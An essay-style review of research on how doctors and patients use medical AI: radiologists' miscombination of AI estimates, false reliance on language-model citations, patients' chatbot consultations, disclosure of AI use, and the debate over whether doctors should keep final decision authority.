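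The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own estimates closer to the AI's and took about 4 per cent longer, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their accuracy. Although the AI's estimates made no difference on average, they improved the radiologists' accuracy when they were close to zero, meaning the AI was confident that the condition was absent, and reduced it when they were in the middle range, where the AI was unsure.

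To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The rule is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. An ideal reader multiplies her own odds by the strength of the AI's evidence. The radiologists behaved roughly as if they were using this formula instead:

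final odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26 × (own odds)^0.88

Both exponents would be 1 for an ideal reader. Suppose a radiologist starts with a probability of 20 per cent and the AI's evidence should multiply her odds by eight. She should end at odds of 2 to 1, or 67 per cent, but with the exponents from the experiment she ends at about 34 per cent.

This is automation neglect, and by itself it would do no harm. A doctor who adjusts her estimate only part of the way in the right direction is still more accurate than one who doesn't adjust it at all. The harm came from a second mistake, treating the AI's estimate as independent evidence when it was based on the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks a condition fairly likely. The AI detects the same shadow and puts the probability at 30 per cent. That is higher than the rate among patients in general, so she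 takes it as further support and raises her estimate. But she had already taken the shadow into account, and because the AI's estimate was only 30 per cent even with the shadow included, she should have lowered hers.

These results seem to conflict with those from the clot hospitals, where radiologists came to accept nearly nine flags in ten. Practice may explain part of the difference. The experiment's participants studied 50 example cases beforehand and never learned what happened to the patients, so they may resemble the clot radiologists in their first months, when rejections were common. However, about 60 per cent of the participants had used AI in radiology before. The two studies also measured different things. A radiologist who gives the software very little weight can still accept most of its flags, because she would have found most of the clots herself.

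### Splitting the cases instead of sharing them

Hospitals might do better to keep the AI's evidence separate from the doctor's if doctors combine the two so badly. For each level of the AI's estimate, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the expected harm from mistakes and the cost of the radiologist's time when the AI decided alone, when the radiologist decided alone, and when the radiologist decided after seeing the AI's estimate. For most patients, it was best to have either the AI or the radiologist decide alone. Showing the radiologist the AI's estimate, which is how hospitals usually use these tools, was rarely best.

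Based on these results, a hospital might let the AI clear the X-rays it rates as almost certainly normal and send the doubtful ones to a radiologist without showing her the AI's estimate. Hiding the estimate matters more here than it did in the fact-checking experiment, because radiologists did worse when they saw uncertain estimates.

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reanalysed the readings of 159 of the radiologists with a method that used both the X-ray and the AI's estimate to choose an arrangement for each case. This beat applying one arrangement to every case by only about 0.025, on a score where the AI alone reached 0.768 for one of the two conditions. As the assumed cost of human time rose, the method eventually gave every case to the AI.

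If cases were split between radiologists and the AI, a radiologist would have full control over the X-rays sent to her and none over the rest. Much of the authority would pass to whoever set the dividing line, who would have to decide how much weight to give a missed diagnosis, as with any decision threshold. The case for splitting also depends on radiologists' mistakes in combining the AI's estimate with their other evidence. Agarwal and colleagues found that if radiologists learned to do this properly, many more patients should go to a radiologist who can see the estimate. A hospital that hid the estimates would give its doctors no chance to learn how to use them.

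### When doctors have no way to check

The chest radiologists at Urbanside could check a result against the scan. *Redefining intelligence* (Van Voorst, 2025), which draws on visits to two hospitals in the Netherlands and two in Estonia, shows what happens with and without such a check. Dutch dermatologists used an algorithm that estimates from a photograph the risk that a mole is cancerous. It rarely missed a cancer but often raised false alarms. One dermatologist said that a high number was only the start of his work, although the algorithm's designers had praised the clear guidance its numbers and colours gave. When an alarming result looked wrong to him, he zoomed in on the photograph and wanted to see the patient in person before doing anything. None of the doctors could explain how they knew when to doubt the algorithm.

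In an Estonian laboratory, an AI system searched blood samples for patterns linked to rare diseases. The staff insisted that a human should always supervise it, yet they trusted every result, and the head of department laughed at the idea that it could make a mistake. They treated its findings as facts and based grant applications and articles on them. Nobody there understood how the system worked, and they could not compare its results with a human's because no human had ever done that job.

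Van Voorst could attend only one short meeting where the staff discussed the results, and a research laboratory differs from a clinic. The Dutch doctors' intuition may also be less reliable than they believe, since the fieldwork didn't test it. But together with the Urbanside study, the two cases suggest that doctors sometimes change their minds when they can examine a result for themselves. When they can't, they seem to keep their own answer if they have one, as the bone-age radiologists did, and otherwise accept the machine's. A rule that a human must review every result does little good when doctors can't examine the result and have no answer of their own.

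### Language models that give reasons

Doctors are used to discussing difficult cases with colleagues. Experts interviewed for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) said that a tool that issues a single recommendation fits badly with that habit, and that chatbots appeal because a doctor can ask follow-up questions. A language model can also provide reasons and sources, which none of Urbanside's tools did, so its answers should be easier to check.

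Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how 46 dermatology physicians used a language model's answers in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the model's answer with excerpts from guidelines, textbooks or case reports. They judged whether the excerpts supported the model's answer and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as the physicians changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

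Because the researchers knew each physician's first answer and the correct one, they could measure neglect and bias separately. When the physician was wrong and the model right, the physician switched to the model's answer 64 per cent of the time. When the physician was right and the model wrong, the physician kept the first answer 65 per cent of the time. So these doctors often ignored correct advice and followed wrong advice.

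Physicians were more likely to follow the model when its citations seemed to support it, whether it was right or wrong. When the model was right, they adopted its answer 77 per cent of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34 per cent if they did not. When the model was wrong, physicians kept only 8 of 23 right answers if a source seemed to support the model, compared with 23 of 25 if none did. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers with convincing citations may also have been the most plausible ones. The result is still worrying, because the physicians were doing what a careful user should do. But they were checking the model against evidence the system had selected, whereas the chest radiologists had checked the tool against the patient's scan. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a similar result for visual explanations, which failed to stop biased AI advice from making clinicians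 less accurate.

The trials that *AI Consilium* summarises also had mixed results. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In another, doctors who used it made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors diagnosed better with the AI than with the usual reference materials, whether it gave a first or a second opinion, but they were not clearly better than the AI alone. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues found that adding a doctor to a good system for reading X-rays did not reliably add the doctor's knowledge to the result.

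Other findings from image-reading tools apply less well to language models. The clot software gives one answer on every scan, whether or not a doctor asks for it, and a hospital can compare its flags with the signed reports. With a language model, the doctor chooses when to ask and how to word the question. The answer may come without a probability that the hospital could use to group cases, and the record may not show what the doctor thought beforehand. A hospital can therefore learn almost nothing from the 84 and 97 per cent agreement rates about how its doctors will treat a chatbot's advice.

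The wording of a question can also affect an AI system's advice. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared language models with practising physicians on more than 6,000 descriptions of patients, varying details that should make no medical difference. The models were more likely than the physicians to recommend unnecessary care, and their advice changed more with the patient's gender or the tone of the text. A doctor who describes a case in an anxious tone may therefore get a recommendation that partly reflects her own anxiety, and then count it as a second opinion. To find out how often that happens, a hospital would have to keep the doctors' questions as well as the model's answers.

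## How patients who consult AI change the doctor's authority

Patients can ask a chatbot for medical advice, often before they see a doctor. When they bring that advice to the appointment, the doctor has to respond to a source that she did not choose and no hospital committee approved.

An adult patient can usually refuse treatment, so the patient has formal authority over whether to go ahead. Doctors have mostly had the real authority, because few patients know enough to question a recommendation. Patients have been like the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, who approves whatever her better-informed subordinate proposes. A chatbot gives patients some of the information they lacked, though that information may be wrong. They also still need a doctor for a prescription or a scan.

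Doctors already give patients a say through shared decision-making, in which the doctor sets out the reasonable options, explains the risks and helps the patient choose. The doctor starts the discussion and decides which options to offer. In *How Does Generative AI Reshape Chinese Patients’ Perceptions of Medical Authority?*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) contrast this with consultations where the patient brings a chatbot's advice. There, the patient starts the discussion and may dispute the diagnosis as well as the treatment. Shared decision-making aims at an agreed plan, whereas these exchanges can strengthen, weaken or otherwise change the doctor's authority. Yuan and colleagues call the result "algorithm-mediated negotiated authority". Negotiated authority is authority that people settle through their exchanges, rather than authority fixed in advance by rank or a licence.

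The contrast is less sharp in some cases. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026) describes a Chinese patient with gum disease who consulted a chatbot about an ordinary complaint, late-night tooth pain.

The chatbot mentioned irrigation (flushing out the infected area) as a possible alternative to extraction. The next day the dentist recommended extraction. The patient, who dreaded it, asked to try irrigation first, and the dentist agreed. The patient had added an option, but the dentist still judged whether it was acceptable.

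### What patients asked and how doctors replied

Yuan and colleagues studied written consultations on Haodf.com, a Chinese medical platform with 280,000 registered doctors. They followed about 10,000 public consultations, searched for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI says", and chose 68 for close analysis.

| Who | Approach | Share of the 68 consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Asked the doctor to check the AI's advice | 80.9% |
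| Patient | Accepted the doctor's view and added the AI's advice to it | 11.8% |
| Patient | Used the AI's advice to challenge the doctor | 7.4% |
| Doctor | Explained how the AI's advice fitted the case | 48.5% |
| Doctor | Dismissed the AI and reasserted authority | 35.3% |
| Doctor | Held back, for instance until test results arrived | 16.2% |

Most of these patients still treated the doctor as the decision-maker. In one of the few challenges, a patient cited AI advice that a combination of treatments was generally safe and asked whether the doctor had missed something. The doctor warned that the combination could cause a sudden rise in blood pressure and told the patient not to use "theoretical safety" to question clinical experience. Yuan and colleagues classify this reply as the doctor reasserting authority, although it also gave a medical reason.

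They report that doctors often reasserted their authority in reply to challenges, and to anxious, muddled messages that they mistook for challenges. But the percentages represent only five challenges and 24 reassertions. So in at least 19 of those 24 consultations, the patient had only asked for a check or had already accepted the doctor's view, which suggests that some doctors defended their authority when nobody was disputing it.

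The percentages don't show how common each approach is among patients generally. Yuan and colleagues stopped adding consultations once new ones no longer changed their categories, a method that is good for identifying types of exchange but poor for measuring how often they occur. The keyword search also missed anyone who used a chatbot without mentioning it, and written messages leave out tone of voice and facial expression.

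### Why other people's endorsement matters

Yuan and colleagues surveyed 607 people, recruited mainly through four leading hospitals in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, about their trust in AI for health questions. When endorsement by family, friends or experts was one standard deviation higher, trust was about a fifth of a standard deviation higher (a coefficient of 0.205), with the other factors held constant. The coefficients were smaller for the AI's perceived capability (0.128) and ease of use (0.115).

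Patients can rarely test a chatbot's medical knowledge, so it makes sense for them to rely on people they trust. A chatbot can get some of its credibility from doctors, even though it might contradict their advice. In the 30 follow-up interviews, one person felt comfortable using AI because their family doctor had suggested it. On the platform, some patients introduced the AI's advice by saying that a doctor friend had told them to check with it.

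Still, endorsement's lead of 0.077 over capability could easily be due to chance, because the published statistics imply a standard error of at least 0.05 for that gap.

The link between perceived capability and trust depended on health literacy, the ability to find, understand, judge and use health information. If the coefficients are taken at face value, the link rises from 0.128 to about 0.28 for someone one standard deviation above average in health literacy, and falls to roughly zero for someone one standard deviation below. The interviews suggest why. One woman said the AI's explanations had given her the confidence to question her doctor, while another person grew more frightened the further they read through a list of possible illnesses. Yuan and colleagues conclude that chatbots may widen existing inequalities, because patients who already cope well with medical information gain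 the most from them.

Low trust isn't always a sign of low ability. One interviewee, an AI engineer, rarely used AI for health questions because he knew its limitations.

The survey's respondents were mostly well educated and young or middle-aged. They answered only once, so the results are correlations, and people who already trust AI may notice more endorsements of it. The survey also measured trust in AI, not in doctors, so it can't show that doctors lost authority. The patients on the platform were anonymous, so Yuan and colleagues had to infer their health literacy from how they wrote.

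### Hidden chatbots and longer appointments

Many of the 48 people Ding and Wang interviewed in China did not tell their doctors that they had consulted a chatbot. They presented its suggestions as their own thoughts, and one feared that the doctor would take the truth as a sign of distrust. Those who did mention the chatbot generally got fuller explanations, though they may have chosen doctors they expected to be receptive.

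A doctor who doesn't know that a patient consulted a chatbot can't correct a mistake that began with the patient's question to it. According to *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026), Jordan Dale, a physician and the chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital in Texas, encourages patients to use OpenAI's ChatGPT Health if they show him the conversation. He warns that its answers fall short when patients leave out context. His invitation also makes the chatbot part of a discussion that the doctor started.

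Whether chatbots weaken trust in doctors seems to depend on whether the two agree. In Ding and Wang's survey of 546 Chinese adults who had used AI for symptoms and also seen a health professional, those who rated the AI's explanations more highly tended to trust doctors more (a correlation of 0.49). This doesn't show that chatbots build trust, because everyone surveyed had used one, the two consultations could concern different illnesses, and some people give high ratings to everything. But interviewees said they trusted a doctor more when the AI had reached the same conclusion or helped them understand a hurried explanation.

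One patient lost some trust in a doctor who disagreed with a chatbot. The chatbot had suggested that the patient's pain could be shingles, but the doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination, which found nothing wrong. The patient's trust fell after another doctor confirmed that shingles could cause such pain, though the patient had still relied on a doctor to settle the matter.

In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, psychiatrists in South Korea described a patient who regularly summarised conversations with AI and asked for the psychiatrist's opinion, which made good use of a short appointment. Other patients requested drugs that a chatbot had recommended, and disagreement with the psychiatrist sometimes made patients less willing to follow treatment. Among the patients in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer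 Patients*, disagreement with the doctor instead lowered trust in the chatbot. These are small studies of people in very different situations, and they don't establish which patients will side with the doctor and which with the chatbot.

The extra work for doctors is easier to see. *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient* (Almalki and AlMubarak, 2026) reports a survey of 393 physicians in Saudi Arabia, of whom 262 had met patients who used AI for health information in the previous six months. Of these 262, 79 per cent said such appointments took longer and 66 per cent found decisions harder. About three-quarters said they discussed the AI's information with the patient. That sounds more welcoming than the replies on the Chinese platform, but doctors may overstate how welcoming they are when surveyed.

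Doctors under 30 had much more favourable views than those aged 50 or over, with average scores of 17.8 and 10.2 out of 25. Older doctors may feel they have more authority to lose, but the gap may also partly reflect familiarity with the tools, which was the subject of one of the five questions behind the score.

### When the hospital's own AI disagrees with the radiologist

A patient may also learn that the hospital's own software disagreed with the doctor. Madanay (2025) tested how people react to this in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, an online experiment with 1,606 US adults. Participants imagined having a scan for lung cancer and read one of four randomly assigned results. A low-risk result led to advice to repeat the scan in six months, and a medium-risk result led to advice to have another type of scan immediately. Participants then chose between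 these two options and rated the radiologist.

| Recommendation | Agreement with the radiologist (1 to 6) | Chose what the radiologist recommended | Rating of the radiologist (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone: wait six months | 4.57 | 63.0% | 7.45 |
| Radiologist and AI: wait six months | 4.55 | 63.3% | 7.55 |
| AI: wait; radiologist: scan now | 4.63 | 64.5% | 7.58 |
| AI: scan now; radiologist: wait | 4.01 | 47.9% | 6.82 |

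The radiologist lost support for recommending less testing than the AI, but not for recommending more. The loss was greatest among people who generally want as much medical care as possible, about 40 per cent of the sample. People who prefer to avoid unnecessary care did not clearly favour the radiologist who recommended less.

People worried about cancer may side with whoever recommends another test, which would explain the results more simply than deference to AI. Even with no AI involved, 37 per cent of participants rejected the advice to wait. A second human radiologist might have had the same effect as the AI, but the experiment didn't test this. The illness was also imaginary, so participants didn't have to face the consequences of their choices.

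Under either explanation, a radiologist has a reason to order a scan she considers unnecessary if patients can see that she dismissed the software's warning.

### Whether hospitals should tell patients about AI

In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 72 per cent said it was extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about using AI in their care (Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). Only 16 per cent said their providers had ever used it, and 46 per cent didn't know, according to *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026).

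Ashoo compares the 16 per cent with an American Medical Association survey in which 81 per cent of physicians used AI in their practices. The 81 per cent includes 9 per cent who weren't sure which uses their practice had, and a doctor who uses AI for some tasks may not use it with every patient.

People who think doctors needn't disclose their use of AI usually compare it with other tools that doctors use without telling patients. An AI developer interviewed for *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* said that patients don't need to know when a doctor has consulted a book or the internet. Some patients agree, including one in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* who said that he wouldn't ask a plumber about his tools either. *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient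 Relationship?* notes that doctors have no precedent for asking permission to use a technology, but still recommends telling patients.

Disclosure may also do some harm, since it takes time and can worry people. *Generative AI as Third Agent* cites a study from outside medicine in which people judged a partner less cooperative when they thought AI had written the partner's replies. When doctors at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, began using AI to draft messages to patients, members of its AI governance committee pointed out that doctors already used other shortcuts and that disclosure might cause concern, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?* They still chose disclosure for the sake of transparency, and each message now states that software generated part of it and names the doctor who reviewed it.

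The legal case for disclosure rests on informed consent, the rule that patients must know the facts relevant to accepting or refusing care. Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, argues that AI's part in a diagnosis is such a fact. US courts already treat a change of surgeon or a trainee's involvement as relevant to patients. Another patient in the prostate cancer study simply wanted to know whether AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

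Some opponents reply that patients consent implicitly once AI becomes standard practice. Bioethics Today's *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning* objects that AI became standard partly through unethical uses. The objection is fair, because patients can hardly have agreed to something they had never heard of.

Rodriguez would require disclosure when AI plays a meaningful part in the judgment rather than serving as a background tool. This answers the comparison with plumbers' tools quite well, since a plumber doesn't get a diagnosis from a wrench. But that line is hard to draw for software like the clot tool. Radiologists in the American study looked closely at only about a third of its alerts, so its part in the diagnosis varied from scan to scan, and the hospital couldn't know beforehand which patients to tell. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of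 Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship* valued openness but expected to decide for themselves when and how to disclose. The drawback is that the people relying on AI would then determine whether anyone could question it.

Telling patients about AI also gives them little control over it. EMARKETER's *Patients want more say in how healthcare providers use AI* reports that 63 per cent of patients want more control over its use in their care. Rodriguez's rule would give them no veto and no right to a diagnosis made without AI. A general notice on an admission form would satisfy many hospitals but leave patients with nothing specific to ask about. Showing the software's finding next to the radiologist's would be far more useful to a patient who wants a second opinion. But Madanay's results suggest that it would also pressure radiologists to order more tests.

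## Whether doctors should keep the final decision

When software and a doctor disagree, the doctor's view prevails almost everywhere. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that its role is to assist. The American College of Physicians says that AI should not replace a physician's decision-making. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey by Sermo, an online network for physicians, in which 99 per cent said that doctors should keep final authority over recommendations made with AI, and none wanted AI to manage routine clinical decisions without oversight. People seldom choose to give up authority, so the survey can't show whether the arrangement is good for patients.

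### The argument from accuracy

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published a direct attack on this consensus, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist who once advised the White House on health policy, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five mental tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
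2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly and doctors who rely on it may lose their skills.
3. Once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together, because the people who try to correct it make its results worse.
4. For these five tasks, then, care from AI alone is likely to be better than care from doctors, with or without AI.

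Emanuel and his co-authors expect autonomous AI to be ready for some real medical work by 2030. To conclude that doctors should give up the final decision, they must also assume that whoever gets the best results on these tasks should make it. A reader could accept all four steps and still reject that value judgement.

Two of the authors have money at stake. Advisory Board (2026) identifies Neal Khosla as chief executive of Curai Health. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, disclosed in a separate Khosla Ventures article, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, that he had invested in a primary-care start-up co-founded by his son, where doctors supervise AI assistants. A company like that could save a lot of money if it no longer needed the doctors. The investment is a good reason to check the evidence carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and the doctors who disagree also have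 incomes to protect.

### What the diagnostic studies measured

The most striking evidence for the first step came two months later, in October 2026, when Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36 per cent for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. The AI was more than twice as accurate only on the very hard cases, but most reports led with that ratio, including Lapid's (2026) *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*.

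*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, explains how the simulation ran. Each of 304 published cases became an exercise that began with two or three sentences about a patient. A doctor or an AI could then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answered, and if the file lacked a test result, the model made up one consistent with the rest of the case. A second model graded the final diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of four or more counted as correct, because the patient's treatment would be much the same as for the correct diagnosis.

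MAI-DxO was one language model playing five doctors. One kept a ranked list of possible diseases, another chose tests, a third argued against the leading theory, a fourth objected to wasteful spending and a fifth checked for consistency. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The panel asked about this before ordering any tests and solved the case for $795. The same model without the panel suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong.

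The 21 doctors in that version averaged 20 per cent. Nori's team had barred them from using search engines or books and from consulting colleagues, partly to stop them finding the published answers. The doctors in the *Science* study had reference materials and scored 36 per cent, so some of the original gap may have come from denying doctors resources they normally use, but the AI's lead remained very large.

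The lead is a less certain guide to who should decide in a real clinic, because none of the journal cases involved a healthy patient. Nori and colleagues therefore could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease that isn't there. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 people who visit a clinic have a serious illness. A system that recognises 83 per cent of them finds about eight. If it also wrongly diagnoses a serious illness in 5 per cent of the other 990, that adds about 50 people, and six out of seven of its serious diagnoses are false. If the error rate is 0.5 per cent, it wrongly diagnoses only about five. A hospital would need to know which error rate is closer to the real one before letting the system order treatment.

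The simulated patient also answered every question accurately and in clinical language, whereas real patients forget things, hide their drinking or describe a pain in the wrong place. The doctors worked alone, though a general physician with a baffling case would normally refer the patient to a specialist. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what happens to patients, and Microsoft plans a study in a hospital.

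A study at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston came closer to practice because it included the records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's o1 model at three moments, from the patient's arrival to admission. On arrival, when doctors know least, the model gave the exact diagnosis or something very close to it in 67 per cent of 76 cases, compared with 55 per cent for a doctor, a difference of nine patients. The model was given only text, so it lacked what a doctor learns by looking at the patient. But o1 dates from 2024, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since.

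The researchers didn't conclude that AI should diagnose on its own, and they called for trials that follow patients forward in time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* quotes one of them, Peter Brodeur, warning that a model could name the right disease and still suggest unnecessary tests that expose a patient to harm.

Breast screening has had such a trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest, helped by the software's marks. Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the other,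 and the AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed, were 12 per cent less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do with AI.

This is much stronger evidence than any simulation, because the researchers waited to see which women developed cancer. But it supports a different arrangement from the one Emanuel and his co-authors want. The software decided how many doctors should read each mammogram, while a radiologist still decided whether to call a woman back. No group had its mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the remaining radiologist improved the results or made them worse.

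### When a doctor's corrections do harm

The third step of the argument, that human review makes a good AI worse, sounds paradoxical but follows from simple arithmetic. Let a be the probability that the AI is right. Let r be the share of its mistakes that a reviewing doctor corrects, and s the share of its right answers that she wrongly changes. After her review, the probability of a right answer is:

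a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

Review improves accuracy only if the mistakes she corrects outnumber those she introduces, which means (1 − a)r > as. Dividing both sides by (1 − a)s gives:

r/s > a/(1 − a)

As the AI improves, the right-hand side grows very quickly, from about 5 when the AI is right 83 per cent of the time to 19 at 95 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor corrects 30 per cent of the AI's mistakes and spoils 5 per cent of its right answers.

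| AI alone | AI after the doctor's review |
|---|---|
| 70% | 76% |
| 83% | 84% |
| 95% | 92% |
| 99% | 94% |

In an interview, *Ezekiel Emanuel: ‘We're going to have autonomous clinical AI’* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel says that the same doctor improves the results of a mediocre AI but worsens those of a good one, with the change coming at about 86 per cent.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy where the AI was better than the people and improve it where the people were better. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI systems can outperform doctors with access to the same systems on complex reasoning tasks, but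 adds that such studies don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

The formula also shows when human review would help. Doctors could review only the cases where the AI is unsure, which lowers a for the cases they see. They could look at evidence the AI lacks, such as the patient's appearance, which should raise r. A hospital could also limit doctors to blocking dangerous actions, giving them fewer chances to overturn a right answer. Step three is therefore a fair criticism of having doctors reread everything with the same information as the AI, but a weak one if they examine the patient.

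An accuracy score also counts every mistake equally. With the 95 per cent AI in the table, the doctor corrects 15 mistakes in every 1,000 cases and introduces about 48. If the mistakes she corrects would have killed people and those she introduces lead to an extra blood test, patients are better off with her review, even though it lowers the accuracy score. On these figures, her review reduces harm if the mistakes she catches are, on average, more than about three times as harmful as those she makes, which published accuracy scores don't show.

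*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a physician's reply to the JAMA article, urges caution because of medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement. That field distinguishes between how a hospital organises care, what its staff do, and what happens to patients. A benchmark of diagnoses measures what staff do, and a hospital can improve on that measure without its patients living any longer.

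### Doctors who lose their skills

The best-known evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths. It compared examinations performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share of these patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

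The speed of the fall is surprising because the doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. But the study included only 19 doctors and didn't assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. The study also can't show whether the doctors would have recovered their skill with practice.

If using AI does weaken doctors' skills, that supports the second step of the accuracy argument, but it is an odd reason for taking the final decision away from doctors, because the hospitals' own use of AI would have caused the decline. Hospitals could instead have doctors do some of their work unaided, as airlines have pilots practise manual flying, and accept slightly worse results on those days. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the doctors' role, since they need the skill much less if they merely approve results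 than if they have to notice when the system has gone wrong or take over when it fails. A hospital that keeps the final decision with doctors but lets their skills decline therefore still has the delay and cost of human review, with less and less of the benefit.

### The argument from accountability

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard defend the doctor's role, though they don't dispute that AI may diagnose better than doctors. Their article appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026, and UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes it at length.

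Parsons and Rodman separate diagnosis, which can be correct or incorrect, from management, which covers the choice of treatments, tests and follow-up. Management means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and they think no single answer is correct for everyone. Guidelines and trials reflect the people researchers studied, while real patients often have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or different aims. A frail woman with a lung clot and a history of falls, for example, might reasonably prefer a lower dose of blood thinner than the guideline recommends. They argue that good doctors often depart from the textbook choice for such reasons, and that somebody then has to answer for the decision.

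Parsons and Rodman conclude that AI can improve the information behind a decision but can't take responsibility for the result. They see that responsibility as the doctor's lasting role. A doctor who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose, and one who expects to see the patient again considers how to preserve the relationship if things go badly.

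The first part of this is less secure than it looks. The Boston study, which Rodman co-authored, also tested management on written cases, and o1 scored 89 per cent while doctors scored 34 per cent. A scoring guide gives points for agreeing with expert opinion, so it may miss the patient for whom the experts' usual answer is wrong. But the result does show that much of management has better and worse answers, and that AI is good at finding the better ones. Doctors also seem willing to delegate some of this work. In a 2026 AMA survey cited by EMARKETER, 30 per cent of the physicians who used AI used it to create treatment plans, and only 17 per cent used it to help with diagnosis.

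The fact that values matter also doesn't mean that the doctor should decide. The woman with the clot is the one who may bleed. If the choice depends on which risk she would rather take, the argument supports giving her the final say, informed by a doctor, an AI or both. Parsons and Rodman do say that doctors must make the hard choices with patients. Their argument justifies having a person who knows her and stays responsible for her care, but it doesn't justify giving doctors a general right to overrule the AI.

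Having something to lose can also distort a decision. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a scan that the patient doesn't need, and Madanay's experiment suggested that patients would think less of a doctor who advised against a scan that an AI had recommended. These fears don't influence an AI system, although they might influence the company that sells it.

### What a signature adds

Most hospitals hold a doctor accountable for a decision by requiring her to sign it. According to Parsons and Rodman, a doctor owns a decision only if she still thinks it through herself and has something to lose if it turns out badly. Many hospitals would struggle to meet this standard. A doctor who signs a result she can't judge has something to lose but hasn't thought the decision through.

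Robert Wachter, a physician, argues in his book that the best care will come from doctors aided by AI. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), he recalls Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, asking whether it is fair that the doctor is the one who gets sued when the AI goes wrong, if it was right the last 20 times and she has learned to trust it.

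Twenty successes in a row are weaker evidence than they seem. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of getting 20 cases in a row right, and one that is right 99 per cent of the time has an 82 per cent chance. The doctor can't tell from her own experience which system she is using. The hospital can find out far more easily because it can pool thousands of cases, yet the doctor is held responsible because she signs off on the decision.

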